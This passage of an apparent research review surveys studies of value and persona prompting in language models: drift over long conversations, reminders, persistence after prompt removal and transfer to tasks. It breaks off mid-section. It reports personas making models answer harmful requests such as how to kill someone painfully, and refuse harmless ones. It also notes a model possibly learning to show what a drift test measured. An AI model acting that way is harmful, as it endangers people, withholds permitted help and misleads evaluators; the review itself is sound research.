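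They also tried leaving the value unstated and showing the model a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in. The average behaviour score was 0.59 with the value prompt, 0.42 with the filled-in questionnaire and 0.56 with both. Results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire alone (0.68) than with the prompt alone (0.66), so it could evidently infer the value from 40 ratings. Flan-T5-XXL, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-235B all scored below 0.2 with the questionnaire alone, which is surprising for Qwen3 because it was the best model in the main experiment. Qwen3's figures are somewhat uncertain, though, because the paper gives its average with the value prompt alone as 0.68 in one place and 0.56 in another.

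Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, compared six ways of changing how eight models rank values: direct instructions, rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Scenarios worked best. Some values, such as privacy and respect, moved together. Neither is one of Schwartz's ten values, so linked shifts also occur outside his questionnaires.

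Tang and colleagues also found that large models' rankings were much easier to change than small models'. We should expect this if the shift comes from understanding and following the prompt, which large models do better. The links between values were also more alike in large models from different families than in small models from the same family. This may be because the large models learned which values go together from much of the same text.

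### How repeatable is the shift?

A shift is the difference between two measurements, and measurements of a model's values can be erratic. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four small models each PVQ item ten times, with no value prompt. Mistral-7B gave the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer at least once on 53% of the items, Llama-3-8B on 78%, and GLM4-9B on all of them. These figures make the models look less consistent than they are, because a move from 4 to 5 counts as a change just as a move from 1 to 6 does. Researchers can also average out this randomness by running each prompt many times, as the value-prompt studies did.

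Averaging can't remove a bias that recurs in every run. Mistral-7B answered consistently when the question stayed the same, but it kept only 21% of its answers after small changes to the prompt. On a separate set of two-option dilemmas, Llama-3-8B tended to pick whichever option came second. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the options, the model chose the same action only 36% of the time.

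Larger models have the same problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

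The answer format can even create a finding. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. When the model had to choose, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison.

More recent models still show these effects. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested 35 model configurations on over 5,000 situations, again without value prompts. Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations that gave enough usable answers. The bias was usually modest, with these configurations picking the first option between 39% and 66% of the time.

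Chetvergov and colleagues also measured values by having the model respond to the same situations in three ways. It rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, or wrote its own. The rankings of the ten values agreed fairly well between ratings and choices (median correlation 0.73), but less well between ratings and written answers (0.43). In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight pairs that included it, and wrote an answer about legal options and safety. Each method would give a researcher a different idea of what the model prioritises in that situation.

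Free-form answers add another source of error because someone has to judge which values they express. Many researchers use another model for this. According to *VALUEFLOW* (2026), different models can score the same text anywhere from strongly against a value to strongly for it. Asking them to rank texts instead gives more consistent results.

If a bias affects the prompted and unprompted model equally, it disappears when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. A shift as large as the ones Hyland and colleagues found should survive most changes of format, but smaller shifts are less likely to. In the same study, changing the questionnaire's pronouns from neutral to feminine significantly altered 8 of the 19 scores. Subtraction also fails when a bias overwhelms the value being measured. If a model always picks the second option regardless of its content, a value prompt will appear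 to have no effect.

### Adopted values or knowledge of people?

Rozen and colleagues take the human-like correlations as a sign that models have a deep, implicit understanding of how human values relate to each other. That seems right, but this understanding is all a model needs to play a role, so we can't tell from the circle whether it has adopted a value system or only knows how people with the prompted value answer. Hyland and colleagues favour the more modest reading and describe their personas as simulations under particular prompts, rather than evidence of stable motives.

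An experiment by Hyland and colleagues suggests where some of the consistency comes from. Psychologists expect a person who gives a high rating to one item about a value to give high ratings to the other items about it. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini for this consistency, using a general prompt with no value persona. When all 57 items were in one prompt, 16 of the 19 values met the usual standard. When the model received each item separately, none did. They conclude that a model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values. A simpler explanation is that nothing carries over between separate requests, so there is no single respondent whose answers could be consistent. Within one prompt, the model can fit its later answers to its earlier ones. A value prompt also gives the answers something in common, because it is present for every item.

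If a model has only learned how people fill in questionnaires, its shift should be less orderly when it can't identify what a question measures. Song and colleagues tested this in several ways. They first confirmed that models can usually identify which value a PVQ item measures. They then used 104 realistic requests, many for personal advice, each with five possible replies. Ratings by 681 people had established which values each reply is associated with, but the models could hardly ever identify those values.

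The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, rather than asking the models about themselves. On the PVQ, the value that an item measures accounted for 53% of the variation in the models' scores, against 23% expected by chance. The realistic replies showed no such order, and those linked to the same value were no more alike in probability than random groups. People's ratings of the same replies did show the order, so the replies alone don't explain its absence in the models.

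The personas gave a similar result. On the PVQ, the shifts they caused resembled the differences between real groups, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the realistic replies, the average was −0.03. The personas did change which replies were likely, but not as the groups' values would predict. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) similarly describes earlier research in which persona prompts had little effect on how models labelled texts but a sizeable effect on how they answered surveys about themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found weak or absent links between some self-reported traits and behaviour.

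Recognition of the questionnaire may not explain all of the order, though. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the order on a personality test weakened in all eight models. On the PVQ it weakened in only five, and the share of variation explained fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect on the PVQ may have been weaker because the rewritten items were still fairly easy to recognise.

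These experiments make it likely that much of the order in models' questionnaire answers comes from the models identifying what the questions measure. They are weaker evidence about value prompts, which Song and colleagues didn't test. A persona such as "female" or "university-educated" provides little information about a person's values, and the real differences between such groups are small. A prompt that names power as a value and defines it gives a model far more information to apply to an unfamiliar request.

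## Does the shift last through a long conversation?

Personas set by a prompt usually weaken as a conversation goes on, even when the prompt stays in the model's input. Researchers call this persona drift. Most of the evidence is about fictional characters and ways of speaking, and very little of it tracks Schwartz values.

### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with each copy sending one message per round. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be joyful. To test whether a copy still followed its prompt in a given round, the researchers went back to that round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had a short program score the new answer. For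 the French prompt, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. The test question never entered the real conversation, so it couldn't affect later rounds.

In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, the copies followed their own system prompts significantly less within eight rounds. Each also began to follow the instructions in the other's system prompt, which it couldn't see, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the other's messages.

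Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Many small units, called attention heads, carry out this process. For each new token, every head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, and tokens with more weight contribute more to the result. In one head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share of the weight stayed about level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen smoothly as the text grew.

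The researchers then increased the system prompt's share artificially:

new share = (old share)^k, with k between 0 and 1.

With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.3. Increasing the share this way reduced the drift. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also reduced it, and worked better late in the conversation. Both methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test when used more heavily. The experiment doesn't show that falling attention caused the drift, because forcing a model to attend to an instruction would probably make it follow the instruction more closely whatever the cause.

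### Fictional characters over 100 rounds

When two models talk to each other, it's hard to separate the effect of a long conversation from the partner's influence. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by writing the user's side in advance. They had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, play eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. The system prompt described the character and included an instruction never to reveal that the model was an AI. They also ran the same models without a persona for comparison.

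Each conversation ran for 102 rounds and took one of two forms. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character about things like childhood memories and favourite books. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

To test a model at many points in a long conversation, the researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from the very start to the end, and pasted the text up to that point in front of every question in five test sets. This let them compare answers to the same question after no conversation, a short one and a very long one, without the huge number of long dialogues that proper testing would normally require.

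A judge model rated how well each reply in the dialogues fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether it stayed in character. In the interviews, these ratings did not fall significantly below their starting level until the last rounds. In the goal-oriented dialogues, they were worse by round 7 and never recovered. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise got worse in both types of dialogue.

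The models' personality scores also became less like the character's known profile and more like those of the model without a persona. These scores rated answers to open-ended interview questions on five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. A separate analysis counted the combinations of words that distinguished answers given with the persona from answers given without it. By the end of the conversations there were 41% fewer, so the persona had faded a lot but was still recognisable. All the conversations stayed well within the models' input limits. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

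Playing a character made the models worse at following instructions, so losing the persona had some benefits. In the interviews, their answers to general requests improved as the character faded, approaching the quality of answers from the model without a persona. In the goal-oriented dialogues, the answers improved at first and then got worse, with or without a persona. These quality ratings are the weakest part of the study, since the judge model and a human rater agreed on only 58% of comparisons. But on a second test, which a program could score, the models were also less accurate with a persona than without one in most rounds.

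The evidence on refusals is firmer, because the human and the judge agreed on 98% of those. At the start, models with personas were more willing than unprompted ones to answer harmful requests, and more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more harmful requests. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, initially answered a question about how to kill someone painfully but refused after 102 rounds. Refusals of harmless requests became more common in the interviews and rarer in the goal-oriented dialogues. Drift back to the default makes a model safer when its persona is murderous, but an operator who had prompted a model to care about honesty would regard it as a failure.

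### Can reminders stop the drift?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played a student with frequent or occasional ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, 14 from each speaker.

After every four turns, four judge models scored the latest messages from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. The percentages in the table compare how fast this total fell after the eighth turn, when the first reminders could take effect.

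| Help given to the model | Average score at first rating | Average score at last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder to reflect its persona | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22 to 27% |
| Whole persona description repeated | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35 to 38% |
| Instructions about the specific behaviours that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

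No method stopped the drift. With the specific instructions, the score still fell by almost 8 points over the conversation, compared with 20 points without help. For the student with only occasional symptoms, the short reminders made no significant difference.

The reminders also wore off quickly. The researchers inserted each one for a single reply and then deleted it. When they repeated the whole persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next if a reminder came in between, and fell by 5.2 points if none did. Part of that difference comes from the steep fall before the first reminder. Intervening only after the judges detected drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule.

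Another model wrote the specific instructions. It read the persona, the recent messages and the judges' ratings, then wrote two to four sentences about which symptoms to show more or less. This method had an unfair advantage because the ratings that guided the corrections used the same 18 symptoms as the final score. As Leins and colleagues acknowledge, the model playing the persona may have learned to show what the test measured without becoming more faithful to the persona overall.

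The measure may also exaggerate the drift. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already described losing her homework and fidgeting in class has less reason to mention them again. Some of the decline could therefore be normal in a long conversation, but there were no human conversations to compare it with.

Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which models kept answering in line with their persona when asked about it directly, but drifted from it in free conversation. If value prompts work the same way, a model could still rate the portraits about money and giving orders as "like me" after 28 turns, even if the value had mostly disappeared from its other replies. Repeating the questionnaire would then make the shift look more durable than it is.

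### The default persona drifts too

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift from a model's default persona, rather than from an assigned one as in the experiments so far. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly of programming, in which people worked with the AI agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions had between 28 and 2,484 user messages, and the agents took many steps of their own between messages.

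The researchers copied a session up to a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy. One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant).

Any long input might change a model's answers, so Ding and colleagues also asked the questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the session. The result is a drift gap:

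drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a gap of 0.83. A positive gap means the content of the session moved the model away from its default persona.

The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 9,643 agent steps. The gap ranged from −0.15 to 1.00 and was at least 0.30 in 17 models. On factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?", it was zero in all but one of the models that were asked them. The drift also extended beyond small talk. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler.

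A model can have a small gap without staying close to the standard assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of about zero because it scored below 1 in both conditions. All 23 models read a session that a Claude model had helped write, so the results for other companies' models measure the influence of another model's text. Nobody has tested all 23 on their own sessions.

Ding and colleagues then used all 57 sessions to study Claude Sonnet 5. Drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and became slightly smaller later on. It didn't reset when the software compacted the conversation by replacing older material with a summary. But the average gap was only 0.165, and across judge models from five families it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, with a consensus of 0.04. We can't be confident that Sonnet 5 drifted meaningfully on average. The differences between models are more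 reliable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had larger gaps than Sonnet 5 under every judge. In a later test of newer models, with far fewer sessions, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

One inserted exchange of about 78 tokens returned nearly every model to its default manner of speaking. The exchange described the model as an AI without aesthetic preferences and included an example of a terse answer. On Sonnet 5, the effect was still near full strength about 100 messages later.

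Part of this effect came from inserting a short, tidy exchange, whatever its topic. On a subset of sessions, Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 with nothing inserted, between 1.90 and 2.16 with exchanges of the same form on unrelated topics such as converting units, and 2.91 with the reminder. The rest of the improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the test questions are about its preferences.

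Still, the reminder worked for far longer than those in the ADHD experiment. One likely reason is that it stayed in the conversation, along with a scripted reply in which the model accepted it, whereas Leins and colleagues deleted their reminders after one reply.

### Do conversations settle into a pattern?

Some conversations between models end in much the same way whatever the topic. Researchers call such an ending an attractor state, a mathematical term for a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other usually moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to writing symbols with few words.

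*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The researchers used system prompts to assign one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content and style close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings of the last messages fell in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when neither copy had been given a side to argue.

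When two different models debated, their last messages were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. To measure how far each model had moved, Ko and Geiping used a scale on which 0 is a model's usual end point and 1 is its partner's. Claude Haiku moved the least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the most, at 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

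After every turn, the researchers asked each model to rate its own position on the topic from 1 to 5. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had been assigned. Some GPT models told to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok, when told to support a statement, continued to support it strongly throughout. How well a prompted position lasts over the same number of turns therefore depends on the model. A position on one topic is an attitude rather than a value, but it is closer to a value than a style of speech is.

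### Why do personas drift?

Three explanations recur in this research: the model attends less to the prompt, returns to its trained default, or imitates the recent conversation. All three could be true at once.

Drift clearly depends on what a conversation contains as well as its length, so it can't be explained by attention that weakens only because the text gets longer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that goal-oriented dialogues weakened personas more than interviews did, even at the same number of tokens. ContextEcho is less direct evidence because it involves no persona prompt, but its filler text was as long as the real session and had less effect on most models. The attention that Li and colleagues measured also depended on more than length, so weakening attention may still explain the drift.

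*Persistent Personas?* documents the return to the default well, with personality scores, word patterns and refusals all moving towards those of the unprompted model. But this would happen even if nothing pulled the model back, because a model whose prompt has lost its influence for any reason behaves as it would without the prompt. A coding session can also change the default, so a persona that fades during one may give way to something other than the assistant in a fresh chat.

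Imitation explains more of the details. A model continues the text it is given, and its earlier replies are a good guide to what comes next. Every in-character answer in an interview gives it another example to follow. A shortbread recipe usually shows less of the character, and the model may copy that plainness in its next reply. Imitation also explains why chatbots adopted instructions they had never seen. It fits the early drift in ContextEcho too, since a few exchanges could be enough to set the tone. The inserted reminder also worked better as a recent exchange than in the system prompt. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score was 3.00 with the exchange and 2.57 with a system prompt that made the same point about the model's identity.

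Luo and Laban (2026) show in *SPASM* that models can also lose track of who said what. They had models with personas talk to other models, and changed only how the software presented the earlier conversation. Instead of an ordinary transcript, each model received one that marked every message as its own or its partner's, with the same words in the same order. In tests with 50 personas, this reduced drift in GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, and human raters no longer found cases of one model coming to mirror the other. Weakening attention to a distant prompt can't easily explain the improvement, because the prompt was just as far away in both versions.

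Repeating the persona just before a reply helps, as the attention explanation predicts. Specific corrections helped even more, which suggests that models may retain the persona but fail to apply it to the current exchange. Leins and colleagues can't confirm this, because their corrections also contained new information about the conversation, which could explain the improvement.

Imitation seems the best explanation of why some conversations cause more drift than others. If that is right, a value prompt should last longest when the conversation keeps giving the model occasions to express the value. A model told to value power should hold that value longer while discussing office politics than while fixing spreadsheets.

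### Do Schwartz values drift?

Unrelated text can change the values a model reports, even without a value prompt. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT with conversations, text formats and encyclopedia paragraphs unrelated to values. These significantly changed its scores on most of the values measured. For example, switching from questions about Python code to questions about C++ had a large effect on its score for achievement.

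*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing whether prompted values last. The researchers told 21 models to play either characters from Tolkien's books or real people. Each model had a short conversation about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem, and then answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers checked whether the characters ranked in the same order on each value whatever the topic. If Gandalf scored higher than another character on benevolence after a conversation about a joke, he should also score higher after one about chess.

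The order of the personas by score changed a lot. A correlation of 1 would mean it never changed, but the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached only 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for real people. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 and 0.20 for Tolkien's characters. These conversations were only three messages long, and stability fell further in longer ones. The figures may overstate the instability, because personas with similar scores can swap places after tiny changes. The models are also old. But the result shows that reported values can be unstable even while the persona prompt is still in place.

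A value prompt is more explicit than a persona such as Gandalf, so the value may be easier to apply after a long conversation. One character description in *Persistent Personas?* is close to a value prompt because it casts the model as Mary Sibley, a schemer driven by "desire for power and revenge". But when the judge rated how well replies matched a character's style, it considered values together with personality and tone, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the desire for power faded at the same rate as the rest of the persona.

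None of these studies gave a model a value prompt and then measured both its questionnaire answers and its behavioural choices repeatedly through a long conversation, with an unprompted copy for comparison. Value prompts initially change questionnaire answers so much that the effect could shrink by half and still be easy to detect. The effect on choices starts smaller and may fade sooner, especially if models keep describing a persona correctly after they have mostly stopped acting like it.

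## What is left when the prompt is removed?

Deleting a persona prompt before testing a model is the closest counterpart to a priming experiment, in which researchers remove the cue before measuring behaviour. The after-effects of such cues in people have mostly failed to replicate. A model's persona can disappear within one turn or outlast its prompt, depending on what else is in the input.

The model's own earlier replies could carry an effect after the prompt is removed. Many agents also keep summaries of old conversations, or memory files that software loads into later sessions, and these could carry an effect even after the conversation is gone.

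### Why a new session starts from the default

A model's early training on a huge range of text makes many personas possible. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that later training makes the helpful assistant the default but doesn't erase the others. A prompt selects one of these personas without changing the weights, so a new session without the prompt starts from the default again. Removing a persona permanently is much harder. The researchers had to change the weights to stop prompts from eliciting rude or sycophantic characters.

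### The agent that stopped being Paul

The most direct test of a deleted persona began with a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. Between conversations, automated "heartbeat" messages prompted the agent to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user said hello. The agent replied that Paul was someone else and that it couldn't message the user on Discord. When the user pointed out that they were reading its reply on Discord, it went back to talking as Paul.

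The failure never appeared in 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including a word-for-word replay of the incident. This counts against Fraile Navarro's initial suspicion that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona.

The real cause was that the software added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a two-turn check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, and the remaining text came from the harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. All 21 messages of the conversation stayed in place, so after the first turn the model still received everything it had said as Paul but no longer had an instruction to be Paul.

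Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately, using the same model. Each session in the main experiment had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a message from the user. A session failed if the agent sent the user a heartbeat acknowledgement, didn't recognise that the conversation was on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Persona in the system prompt on every turn, then heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
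| Persona only on the first turn, then heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| Persona only on the first turn, but a human conversation full of Paul's character instead of heartbeats | 0 of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else |
| Persona missing, then restored for the user's message | 10 of 10 sessions recovered |

All ten sessions with just one heartbeat failed. More heartbeats changed only how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, half the agents replied with only the acknowledgement. After 15, none did, and they were more likely to explain that the message was for Paul.

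The conversation could therefore carry the persona forward for at least one turn, but only if it had the right content. This fits the idea that models imitate recent text. After a chat with the user, the latest reply in the input is in Paul's voice, whereas after a heartbeat it is a routine acknowledgement that any assistant could have written. Fraile Navarro can't say whether it mattered more that the heartbeats were automated or that they contained so little of Paul's persona.

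The agents that stopped being Paul usually became Claude, the assistant. Fraile Navarro connects this with *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of models' default persona and how conversations move them away from it. But the harness's own system prompt was still in the input, so the agents may have been following that prompt as well as returning to a trained default. Running the same sessions with an otherwise empty system prompt would help separate the two explanations.

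### Represented and enacted identity

In the original incident, the user's objection seemed to restore the Paul persona. In the experiments, the same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions, and even those recoveries were misleading. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents from this experiment and a larger repeat of it "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose system prompt had contained the persona throughout. In another experiment, where the user's message didn't mention Paul's name, none of the ten agents treated Paul as someone else, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked.

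Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes between represented and enacted identity. An identity is represented if the model's input contains information about it, and enacted if the model uses "I" to mean that identity. A typical control agent said that it was Paul, running on Opus 4.5. An agent that had only seemed to recover might say that it was Claude and that "Paul" was the bot's name. Both agents draw on the same information, but the first speaks as Paul and the second as Claude.

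Such answers were hard to code under the original scheme because they mention both names. The scheme counted between 6 and 17 of the 17 control agents as Paul, depending on which of three AI coders applied it. Fraile Navarro then wrote a new scheme based on which identity claimed to be speaking, and the three coders agreed on every answer. The conclusion doesn't depend on the new scheme, which matters because changing a scheme after seeing the data is usually a reason for doubt. The original scheme, applied by the coder chosen in advance, gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

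The distinction weakens the result about human conversation. Those 20 agents never treated Paul as someone else, but the later experiments show that an agent can pass that test and still call itself Claude.

The study covers one model, one main persona and one agent framework, and it measures identity rather than values. An agent that calls itself Claude might still act on priorities it showed as Paul. Conversely, after a developer deletes a power prompt, the model might correctly report that its earlier answers favoured power but make the same choices as an unprompted model.

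Three months after the incident, someone independently reported the same fault in OpenClaw, the agent software on which Paul's harness was built. The developers then made OpenClaw send the persona on every turn by default. Users have reported similar problems with two other agent tools, Claude Code and pi. An operator could easily miss the fault, because the earlier messages are all still there and the agent may behave normally. In Paul's case, the delivery software also made the fault harder to see by stripping heartbeat acknowledgements, which were evidence of it, from replies. It would have deleted 9 of the 37 faulty replies and removed the acknowledgement from another 19.

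### What earlier replies carry

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed personas on a much larger scale in *ANIMASK*. Six models played characters from 40 stories. The researchers compared each character's action at 3,846 decisions with the action the same model chose without the persona, when it had only basic facts about the character and the story so far. They rated each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line through force or deception. The persona demonstrably changed the rating in fewer than one in five decisions.

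Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the models' defaults, which fell within what the persona would accept about three times in four. But the story so far included what the character had done under the persona, so some of the persona's influence may have survived its deletion. The characters' interview answers fit their personas throughout, but their interview scores didn't predict how much the persona affected their choices. Here too, the persona was clearly represented but didn't always determine what the model did.

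The best evidence that replies can carry behaviour by themselves comes from an experiment with no persona prompts. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model start a series of tasks, such as shopping or planning a trip, and another model finish it. They measured how far the second model took on the first one's habits:

shift = (habit with inherited history − habit with own history) / (first model's habit − second model's habit).

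In shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned its budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. When it took over a task with the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The two models have different weights, so the habits could only have passed through the text and the state in which the smaller model left the task. These are working habits rather than values, and the selected habits transferred less in web searches, where documents fill much of the history.

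*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a behaviour persists from one reply to the next. Its measure adds the probability that a behaviour recurs after occurring to the probability that it stays absent after being absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. It averaged about 1.6 for refusals but only 1.1 for factual errors. Some of this persistence may come from the questions, because the researchers put similar ones next to each other, and these tend to get similar answers anyway. The effect was weaker when the topics were unrelated, so a deleted value prompt may also matter less once the subject changes.

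The conversation history doesn't always matter, though. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), a study of how models describe themselves under therapy-style questioning, compared continuous conversations with a fresh chat for every question. The average difference in how often certain themes came up was only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, although the effect varied a lot between models.

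What survives a prompt's removal may depend on how often the later text expresses it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, let two very small models write freely after pairs of prompts that differed in a detail, the wording, the genre or the language. A simple classifier then predicted from a short stretch of the output which prompt had preceded it. After 512 tokens, it still identified the language more than 80% of the time, against 50% by chance, but it could no longer reliably detect any of the other differences. Each sentence in French makes the next one likely to be in French too, while a detail may never come up again. Values probably fall in between, because only some replies give a model occasion to express them.

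Xiang also followed both prompts with the same text, written by a person, so that the text couldn't carry any difference between them. The difference in the models' internal states shrank roughly as

difference ∝ t^(−α), with α mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers,

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Each doubling of the text therefore reduced the difference by a third or slightly more. This suggests that late in a long text, even a prompt that is still present works mainly through what the model has already written. Chat models, which learn to give system prompts priority, may behave differently. Paul's persona depended heavily on whether the prompt was there.

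*ImplicitMemBench* (2026), which includes a priming test for language models, similarly describes them as repeating keywords from an earlier passage without picking up its theme. Models, like people, may therefore be unlikely to show the kind of subtle after-effect that priming researchers looked for in humans.

A prompt can also keep affecting a model after a second prompt tells it the opposite. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a small model that handles text and images a personality prompt, had one exchange with it, and then told it to have the opposite personality. On a five-point scale, the model scored 4.0 for openness without a prompt and 1.0 when told from the start to be low in openness. When it was first told to be high in openness and then told to be low, it scored 2.3. Since the first prompt stayed in the conversation, we can't tell how much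 of the difference came from that prompt and how much from the model's earlier reply.

### Do summaries and memory files carry the effect?

Telling a model to disregard the earlier conversation works poorly as a way to remove an after-effect. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer over several turns and then withdraw the pressure. A model counted as recovered if its answers returned almost exactly to what they had been without the pressure. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a retraction by the user, a new system instruction and a request to check the answer each restored only two or three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, and removing the conversation restored all 14. That last result is close to guaranteed, because the model then receives almost the same input as it did before the pressure. The pressure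 came from a user rather than a persona prompt, but the experiment shows that text can keep influencing a model after someone retracts it.

Summaries also reduced the transfer of habits in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, but a small Qwen model completed only 14.7% of its remaining tasks, on average, with a summary, compared with 28.6% with a larger model's full history. Summaries don't reliably clear an after-effect, since automatic compaction did not reset persona drift in the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied.

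A memory file can carry a shift further than a conversation can, because software loads it into new sessions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. While the second description was in place, the agent dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence, and it could save what it learned. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. On five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, another model scored how decisive the answers were. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the original description came back. The share of the shift that survived was therefore

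(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Some of this large remaining shift may have come from instructions in the agent's memories rather than from the deleted prompt. For example, a note that users prefer quick, confident answers would make an agent more decisive even if its self-description had never changed. Tallam's experiment had no agent that kept the careful description throughout while dealing with the same users, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the deleted description.

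## Does the shift carry over to tasks the prompt does not mention?

A prompted persona usually carries over only partly to other tasks. The model describes itself as the prompt specifies, but its choices change less, and how much they change depends on how closely the prompt's wording matches the available actions. Personas also affect unrelated tasks, such as card games and maths questions.

In experiments by Yehudai and colleagues, models' value ratings correlated with their charity choices roughly as people's do. Most other research on transfer studies personality traits rather than values, and its results are less encouraging.

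### Agreeable on paper

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 chat models personas built from words for a personality trait, then tested behaviours that psychologists link to that trait in people. One persona was agreeable, and the matching behaviour was sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user. The researchers gave each model a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then presented it again, preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and checked whether the model changed its answer.

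The other persona had strong self-control, and the behaviour paired with it was risk-taking in the Columbia Card Task. In this game, the player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. A self-controlled player should stop earlier.

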